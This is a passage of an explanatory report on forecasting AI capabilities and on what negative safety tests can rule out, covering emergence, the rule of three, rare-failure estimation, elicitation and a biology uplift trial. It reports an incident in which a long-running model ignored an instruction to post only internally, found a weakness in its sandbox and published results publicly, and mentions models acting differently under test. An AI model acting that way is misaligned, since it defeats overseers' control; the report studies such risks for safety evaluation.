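Among models without a reasoning feature, the highest score rose by about 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted this faster trend to the 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026, and extended it to the end of the year. The trend gave a score of about 165 for early September. GPT-6 Astra came out that week and scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That was 16 points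 above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, which is a rise of about 15 points a year.

The next record fitted the trend less well. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174. The trend line gave 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the score was at the very top of the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but call the score "just one data point". By then Epoch had changed its statistical method and listed Astra at 169, three points higher than on its release. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, so a modest revision can look like a change in the rate of progress.

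Trends can also change. A forecaster who extended the older, slower trend from February 2025 would have predicted a top score of about 146 in November 2026. That is 28 points too low, equal to two years of progress at the faster rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this break by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a sudden rise between them. Several curves that bend upwards also did well, and some that did well on individual measures would eventually imply far faster growth. Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It published the report 19 months after the first reasoning models appeared, and another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, before any reasoning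 models had appeared. A regulator watching the index might therefore learn of a change in speed long after it began.

A single number also does not show differences between fields. At its release, Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. The acceleration that Epoch found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained only for biology, for example, could be dangerous and still rank well below the leaders.

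Lewis's objection that AI capability has no interval scale also applies to the index, so a rise from 160 to 170 may not add as much danger as one from 150 to 160. Notes from the Circus, a commentary newsletter, compares intelligence scores with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which diamond is one step above corundum but about four times as hard. The objection doesn't undermine the forecast of Astra's score, because the forecast and the result used the same scale.

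### Why test scores jump

Scores on individual tests have moved much less evenly. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the neutral harness in September. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose in a similar way. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10% in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 has scored 88%. The higher score is for a revised version of the problems, which may explain some of the rise.

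A steady index and jumping test scores are compatible. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates the index to the expected score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's position on the index, *b* is the position at which a model would score 50%, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 on the index and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5. At 14 points a year, progress would cover that gap in less than a year. On a test with a steepness of 1/3 and a midpoint of 156.5, a model at 150 would score 10% and a model at 162.5 would score 88%. If the steepness were 0.1, the same two models would score 34% and 65%. The same gain on the index therefore looks like a sudden jump only on the steeper test.

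To forecast with this relationship, people need to know its steepness and midpoint, which they can estimate well only after some models have scored in the middle of the range. If models score 0.5% and the steepness is 1/3, they are 16 index points from the midpoint, or about 14 months away. If the steepness is 0.1, they are 53 points away, or nearly four years. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading model passed 50% within about six months, sooner than either calculation would suggest. Progress on a test is therefore hardest to forecast when the test is new, which is also when a regulator would most like to know how long it will stay useful.

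### The record of expert forecasts

Experts have recently tended to underestimate how well AI models will score on specific benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from specialists and experienced forecasters. Its median expert predicted that models would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but they reached 33%. By May 2026, models had also nearly reached the 80% time horizons (the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability) that the institute's forecasters expected for the end of the year.

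Forecasts have erred in both directions. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has moved later, so by their current judgement, forecasters there had expected it too soon. The earlier shift toward sooner dates was larger. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of this kind, based on stated capability thresholds, had shrunk from about 50 years to about five by 2025.

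Prediction-market traders forecast the Epoch index fairly well. In late March 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 29% chance to a final figure between 170 and 175, more than to any other range. Fable 5.2's score of 174 falls within that range, though another model could still beat it before the year ends. The traders gave about 38% to lower scores and 33% to higher ones. A government could have used that forecast to prepare for a range of outcomes, but it would have been a weak basis for a rule that assumed one of them.

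Survey answers about more distant events are much less stable. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two dates in the newer survey are 69 years apart, although a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Businesses would need time to adopt such machines, which accounts for part of the gap. But the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which suggests that many respondents have no firm estimate.

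Outsiders judge forecasters by checking whether events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five, which requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few of these, and nobody can compile such a record for the arrival of human-level AI because it happens only once. The recent misses give some reason to expect faster progress than the median expert does, but they are too few to show how much faster.

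### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Index trends and test forecasts concern abilities that people already measure. Monitoring has a more serious problem if new abilities appear without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By that definition, nobody can predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. Typically, models score no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger ones score far better.

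In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of score, a dispute that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task has *n* steps, the model completes each with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task, then the probability of success is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

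The table shows what happens to tasks of three lengths as a model gets steadily better at each step.

| Success on each step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the completion rate from 12% to 82%. A tester who recorded only completed tasks would see what looks like a sudden new ability, while one who recorded the share of correct steps would see a rise of nine percentage points. This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that failures are independent. A model that corrects its own mistakes would do better, and a single very hard step could keep the completion rate low.

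Monitoring can give earlier warning if testers score the parts of a dangerous task separately. The harm can still appear suddenly. An attack that needs 20 successful steps does no harm when only 18 of them work, but completing all 20 can go from rare to routine in one generation of models.

### Objections to the mirage argument

Some jumps remain when testers change the scoring method. Schaeffer and colleagues drew on work showing that the probability a model gives to the correct option in multiple-choice questions improves smoothly as models grow. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that these questions test whether a model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. A model could give more probability to all the plausible options without getting better at choosing between them.

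Du and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true answer, so lower is better. Suppose one model always puts all its probability on the first of four options, and another gives each option 25%. If each option is correct equally often, the first model's average Brier score is 1.5 and the second's is 0.75, though neither model does better than chance. A smooth improvement in the score can therefore come partly from changes unrelated to the ability, and may hide a jump in the ability.

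*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists tasks on which performance remains discontinuous under the critics' preferred scores, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. It also questions the critics' finding that most scores on a large benchmark show no emergence. The critics counted a case as emergent only if the gap between the best and worst results was at least 100 times the median difference, and many sudden improvements might fail that test.

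Showing that an ability is new is also difficult. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes research that attributes many supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, combined. On that view, part of what looks like a new ability is an old one that somebody has found a way to use. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), claims of emergence assume that simpler models lack the ability and that larger ones have not just memorised the answers, and nobody has conclusively verified these assumptions.

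The evidence suggests that coarse scoring causes some sudden jumps in measured ability, while others still appear with better scoring. A flat trend is therefore not reassuring to anyone who doesn't know which kind of jump a dangerous ability would show.

### Predicting a task from scale

Developers can forecast one result of a training run quite well before it starts. A model's loss, the measure from which perplexity comes, falls along a smooth curve as compute increases:

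$$L(C) = H + kC^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is the compute, *H* is again the unavoidable part of the loss, and *k* and *α* are constants that developers estimate from smaller runs. If *α* is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the avoidable loss. To forecast the score on a task, developers also need to know how that score relates to the loss.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second step. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear once the loss falls below a threshold, and they propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size. This helps explain why a small model trained on a lot of data can have an ability that a larger, less trained one lacks. But researchers locate the threshold by testing models on both sides of it, so until a model crosses it, they see only flat performance.

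Some abilities may not improve as a model's loss falls. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that factual knowledge did not improve with scale the way procedural abilities did, even as the loss fell. A forecast that assumed every ability improves as the loss falls would have overestimated these models' factual knowledge.

Small errors also grow when a developer uses a model's predicted loss to forecast its performance on a task. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will complete each step of a 20-step task with a probability of 95%, give or take two percentage points. At 93% the model would complete the whole task 23% of the time, and at 97%, 54% of the time. An excellent forecast for each step can thus leave wide uncertainty about the model's ability to complete the whole task, which is the ability a safety rule covers.

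### Chance and early signs during training

Even a perfect account of how scale affects abilities would leave some uncertainty about what a particular model will learn. Training starts from random numbers, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) presents evidence that these starting values can determine whether a model acquires an ability. Models of the same size tended either to solve a task reliably or to fail it entirely, and the share that succeeded rose with size. The paper's experiments used language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each. Abilities appeared sharply when a model learned certain attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one.

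Progress could look smooth when averaged over many such models. But a company usually trains only one model at the largest size because computing power is expensive. That model either has the ability or doesn't. Whether large models behave like these very small ones is unknown. If they do, the best possible forecast before training would be a probability.

Researchers can forecast capabilities better once training is under way. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and predicted when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction relies on a simpler component that lets the model look back at the previous token. The models formed this component in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The median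 warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss alone ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the component formed in ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. The simple rule gave a false alarm for all ten, while a rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none.

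If the same warning were possible in a three-month training run, a developer would have about two weeks to pause, test the model or tighten security. But Howe could watch for the early sign because researchers already understood how induction works. Nobody has a similar understanding of how a model plans a cyberattack, for example, and Howe limits the claim to named abilities with known precursors in small models. The method also can't help a developer decide whether to train a model, because it begins only after that decision.

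A model can gain abilities that its developer did not aim for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 became substantially better at controlling robots, even on tasks the company never explicitly trained it for. On a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran this test itself, as its *Claude Fable 5.2* notes. If no test for robot control had existed, the same improvement could have gone unnoticed until a user tried it.

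### What each forecast can support

A forecast of overall ability is good enough for planning. Governments can use it to decide how quickly to hire technical staff, when to replace tests and how often to review their rules. They should also plan for progress ahead of the trend. The top of Epoch's prediction interval for November was about 6 points above the trend line, or five months of progress. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months and could arrive five months early, the trigger for a response has to be a further 2.4 times lower. The earlier example of a 12-month response would then need a trigger at about one nineteenth of the dangerous level instead of one eighth. This assumes that the capability tracks the index, which may be wrong for any particular capability.

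Regulators could also respond to departures from the trend, for example by requiring extra testing whenever a new model scores above the prediction interval. If the forecast is well calibrated, about one record score in 20 would exceed the interval by chance, so this trigger suits a limited response, such as two more weeks of tests, much better than a halt in development.

Forecasts of scores on a named test can support if-then commitments once models score in the middle of the test's range. Before then, officials cannot tell whether they have six months or four years. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, so a law that named one might soon be out of date. It would be safer to let an agency replace the test and require it to keep some of the questions secret. Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking forecasters conditional questions. An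 estimate that AI will be able to run a cyberattack by a certain date is less useful to a government than an estimate of how much a proposed waiting period would delay that date.

No forecast gives a date or description for abilities that nobody has named. The steady rise of the index is still some evidence that more such abilities will appear, and advocates of precaution can reasonably cite it to support a limit on general progress. Advocates of monitoring can cite the same trend as a reason to examine models at regular points on the index, using open-ended tests as well as tests for known dangers. If chance affects large models as it does small ones, developers would have to examine each newly trained model, even one with the same design and training data as a model that had already passed.

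## What a negative test result can and cannot rule out

A company that strengthens its safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a capability has to decide what evidence would rule one out. The usual evidence is a negative result, meaning that testers looked for a dangerous ability or behaviour and did not find it. METR's tests could no longer measure the full extent of models' abilities because the models passed nearly everything. Negative results have the opposite problem, because a model can fail a test for many reasons besides lacking the ability. Statisticians can quantify some of this doubt, but how far their estimates can be trusted depends on how closely the tests resemble real use and how hard the testers tried.

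### No failures in n trials

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and never see a particular failure, such as an answer that helps someone make a weapon. If the failure has probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

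Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to estimate the maximum likely rate of side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. The table shows what it implies for a model that people use a million times after testing.

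| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in those runs would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The row for 520 runs matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security vendor's research lab, calculates how much evidence a clean result on such a test provides. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean runs favour the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, they favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, because testers would expect fewer than one failure at either rate. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common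 failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the rule of three to calculate that testers would need about 3 billion runs without a failure to establish a rate that low.

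The runs also have to be independent, but test questions often are not, because writers produce many variations on a few templates. If 520 questions come in families of 25 whose results have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 153 independent questions. That raises the upper bound to roughly 2%.

Developers often leave out the figures readers need for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that developers count different things as a trial. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted each task as one trial, even though the model had 30 attempts at it. A reported "0%" may also be a small percentage rounded down.

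A very low success rate doesn't mean the model lacks the ability. A model that gives a usable answer once in 10,000 attempts has the necessary knowledge, and an attacker can keep asking or find a better way to ask.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

To use the rule of three, testers have to know what failure they are counting. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance of something new while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and ecologists now use it to estimate how many species they have missed. If *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once in *n* results, the chance that the next result is of a new kind is about

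$$U \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

If you set aside each of 1,000 results in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 999, the kind will be missing only if it occurred exactly once. If 20 kinds occurred exactly once, 20 of the 1,000 results would have been of a new kind, so the chance that the next result is of a new kind is about 2%.

That estimate can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, an estimate from 1,000 results is within about 16 percentage points of the true chance. With the 2% estimate, the true chance could therefore be as high as 18%. Guaranteeing a margin of one percentage point would take about 257,000 results. The actual error is usually smaller than the guaranteed margin, because the guarantee has to hold even in the worst case.

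Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to fuzzing, a software testing method in which one program feeds another huge numbers of inputs to try to make it crash. If the program hasn't crashed yet, a crash would be a new kind of result, so the chance that the next input causes a crash cannot exceed the chance that it produces something new. Similarly, an upper bound on the chance of seeing any new kind of AI behaviour would also apply to the dangerous kinds, even if nobody had named them.

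*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI agents. Developers usually look at results as they arrive and stop testing when the results look good. Ordinary bounds hold only if developers choose the number of tests beforehand, because checking repeatedly gives them many chances to stop after a lucky run.

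Li and colleagues solve this by treating the tests as a series of bets, made by an imaginary gambler, that the chance of a new failure is below a chosen limit. In a simplified version with a limit of 10%, the gambler's money grows by 10% after each session without a new kind of failure and falls by 90% after a session with one. Testing stops when the money reaches 20 times the starting sum. If the true chance of a new failure is still above the limit, the money reaches that level at most 5% of the time. The gambler needs 32 sessions in a row without a new failure to reach it, close to the 30 given by the rule of three. One new failure cancels the gains from about 24 sessions.

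Actual agents need much more testing because they keep failing in new ways. Li and colleagues used an AI judge to help sort the failures in nearly 5,000 recorded coding-agent sessions into 538 kinds. When they drew sessions from this set, they needed about 3,045 on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%, which is still a loose limit.

The result also depends on how testers sort failures. If they put every unwanted deletion of data in one category, they will stop finding new kinds of failure sooner than if they separate accidents from attempts to hide evidence. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it.

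The estimate gives the chance of something new, but not how much harm it would do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how much knowledge, such as mathematical theorems, a model has but has not yet shown. If many theorems appear only once or twice in the model's answers, it probably knows many others that did not appear. A regulator could learn from this that a model knows much more than its tests revealed, but not what that knowledge is. The estimate also assumes that people keep asking in the same way, and a new method of prompting could bring out more.

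### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Testers can learn something about rare failures without waiting for one to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to each test query, even when it nearly always refuses. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extend the pattern to a much larger number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, their method assumes that for large *n*

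$$-\ln Q(n) = k\,n^{-b}$$

where *k* and *b* are constants that they estimate from those ten queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If *Q* is the worst query's chance, this tenfold increase in queries has reduced −ln *Q* by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who ran 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answers, but an attacker who found the worst of 100,000 queries and sent it 41 times would have an even chance of success.

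When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention before release, but a safety limit would require much more precision. Across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold range, so extrapolating from thousands of queries to billions goes well beyond their evidence. The forecasts also concern behaviours that the testers chose in advance, and depend on the assumptions that real users' queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't change their approach after seeing the model's answers.

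Testers can also make the failure more common, then correct for this when estimating its rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, samples answers from that version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's failure rate is then about one in a million, which testers can estimate without running it millions of times. However, they need access to the model's internals, and they will underestimate the rate if the original fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

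### When the tests differ from real use

All these methods measure how a model behaves on the tests. If real use is different, a clean record may put no upper bound on how often the model fails there. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users. The test requests were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference may matter less for deliberate misuse, since real attackers may write requests much more like those in the tests. Kaur could not check this, because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

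OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap by testing new models on old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers remove identifying details from past conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their forecasts before they could see any data from real use.

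A forecast that others can check after release is much better evidence than a score on an artificial test, but it cannot rule out very rare failures. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had been clean tests of a single model, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 2.3 per million. Old conversations also show only what people asked of earlier models, and people may give a more capable model different work. Williams and colleagues found that tasks involving outside tools were the hardest to simulate, because testers have to reconstruct files and websites that may have changed.

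OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on an internal chat service. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was running, and then published the results on a public website.

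Short tests can correctly limit the estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds without showing how often a model would succeed during a long task. Suppose 300 clean tests, each with one attempt to get around a restriction, show that an attempt succeeds at most 1% of the time. A model that keeps trying could make 100 attempts in one session. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 63% of sessions.

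OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following several weeks.

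That report is also a negative result, and its value depends on how quickly OpenAI notices failures. The Hugging Face attack may have involved a different model, but OpenAI's delay in tracing it shows that a serious failure can go unnoticed for days.

### When testers fail to bring out an ability

A company that wants to rule out a capability needs to know what a model could do with skilled help. This depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Kaur treats a whole campaign by skilled testers as one trial, however many prompts they write, because they choose each prompt after seeing the last answer. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a campaign gives a positive result if the model is dangerous, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. After *n* independent campaigns that all come back negative, the evidence favours the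 acceptable model by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)^n$$

to 1. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is 90% and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, one negative campaign gives odds of 9 to 1, and three give 729 to 1. A few good campaigns can therefore provide more evidence than thousands of fixed questions.

Testers can estimate *q*<sub>1</sub> with a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. If they also fail to elicit the ability from that model, their failure with the new model is very little evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur says developers routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them.

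The success rate with the control may also overstate the chance of success with the new model. If the true chance is 30% instead of 90%, three negative campaigns give odds of only about 2 to 1.

More campaigns can add only limited evidence if all the testers lack the same method. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model with the ability would reveal it only through a prompting technique that no tester knows. All the campaigns together would then miss the ability at least 5% of the time, so the evidence against it could never exceed 20 to 1, however many campaigns there were. Language models' ability to add large numbers was hidden in this way until people asked them to work step by step. A similar limit applies if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

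Whether odds of 20 to 1 are enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable would still think there was about a 5% chance that it was dangerous. By Kaur's rule, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs odds of 100 to 1. In this example, no amount of testing by the same methods would produce those odds.

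### What the biology trial shows

Researchers can measure uplift, the help a model gives people, with a two-group comparison like the one Karnofsky describes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind for laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these people, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

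The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

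Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the group with AI, 69% grew cells in culture, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

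That estimate does not establish uplift either. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative. Under their model, the probability that AI helps at a typical task is about 86%, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously and to run a larger trial. The trial does not prove either that AI is safe in biology or that it is dangerous.

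Even an average effect of zero would not rule out the possibility that AI could make a few people dangerous. If none of the 77 participants with AI had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate among similar novices would still have been about 4%. Bans and safeguards against mass-casualty weapons are mainly meant to stop the few people who would succeed, and a trial of this size provides very little information about them.

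The participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. All had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so the problem was not simply too little use. A determined attacker might practise for longer or find an expert in prompting. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the people who finished had not shown that they could do the whole job on their own.

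The trial provides even less evidence about later models. It ended in August 2025, and GPT-5 became available to the participants only in the last weeks. The highest score on Epoch AI's capability index has since risen from 150 to 174. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would help, but eight weeks of laboratory work, plus recruitment and analysis, would take up much of the time before the next one.

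### Evidence that would bound more

A negative result rules out more when the test is easier than the real task, as when biology questions are simpler than advising on a weapon. Testers can also have more help than an attacker would, such as a version of the model that never refuses, extra training in the relevant skill, or expert assistance. If the model still fails, it will probably fail for a less well-equipped user too. The size of this safety margin is a matter of judgement, now that Anthropic has given up its fixed sixfold margin. The margin also shrinks as people find better ways to use a public model, so developers would need to repeat the tests after release.

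Outside testing reduces the chance that everyone has missed the same thing. Suppose a company's testers have a 20% chance of lacking the method that would reveal an ability. Their negative results can never give odds better than 5 to 1. If an outside team has the same, independent chance of lacking it, the chance that both lack it is 4%, and the limit rises to 25 to 1. The gain is much smaller if the outsiders use the company's own prompts and tools. Kaur wants independent bodies to hold secret test questions and to judge whether a company's tests were good enough to support its claims, since the company has an interest in a favourable answer.

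Staged release provides evidence from real use. After *n* clean uses, the rule of three limits the expected number of failures in the next *n*/3 uses to one. A developer that expands use tenfold at each stage therefore accepts up to 30 expected failures in the next stage. Accepting them is reasonable when people can notice and correct the failures quickly. OpenAI, for example, was able to pause access to its long-running model while few people were using it. Staged release is a poor way to learn about a failure that could kill many people the first time it happens.

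For that kind of failure, limiting what the system can reach may help more than running another test. If a failure can cost at most $1,000 and happens in at most 1% of uses, the expected loss is at most $10 per use, even if nobody knows what form the failure will take. Without a limit on the damage, a bound on the failure rate does not bound the expected loss. Controls outside the AI system, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, can work the same way.

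Such limits can also make testing practical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers ordinary software for which engineers can prove that most inputs are safe. If they want a failure rate below one in a billion, and have proved that only one input in a million could cause a failure, they need to show that the program fails on fewer than one in a thousand of those inputs. That takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure, instead of 3 billion. Nobody can give such a proof for a large language model, but engineers sometimes can for the simpler software that controls which files, machines and commands the model can use.

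The proof has to cover the barrier actually in place, and OpenAI's model found a weakness in its sandbox within an hour. A computer with no network connection is a much stronger barrier, but the model can then do only the work that people bring to it. Those people can still be harmed by following its advice.

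## What acting too early and too late has cost

When no test can show whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, regulators risk either a false alarm or a missed danger. Other technologies provide an incomplete record of how much harm each mistake does and how much of it people can undo.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, producing recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg did this with a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague worried that the recombinant DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg held off on further work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

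On July 26, 1974, Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers to stop such experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued those rules in July 1976.

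The NIH rules assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological containment. At the second of the three biological levels, researchers had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the third, they also had to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The NIH regulated how well the bacteria survived because researchers could measure that, while nobody could measure how dangerous the new organisms were.

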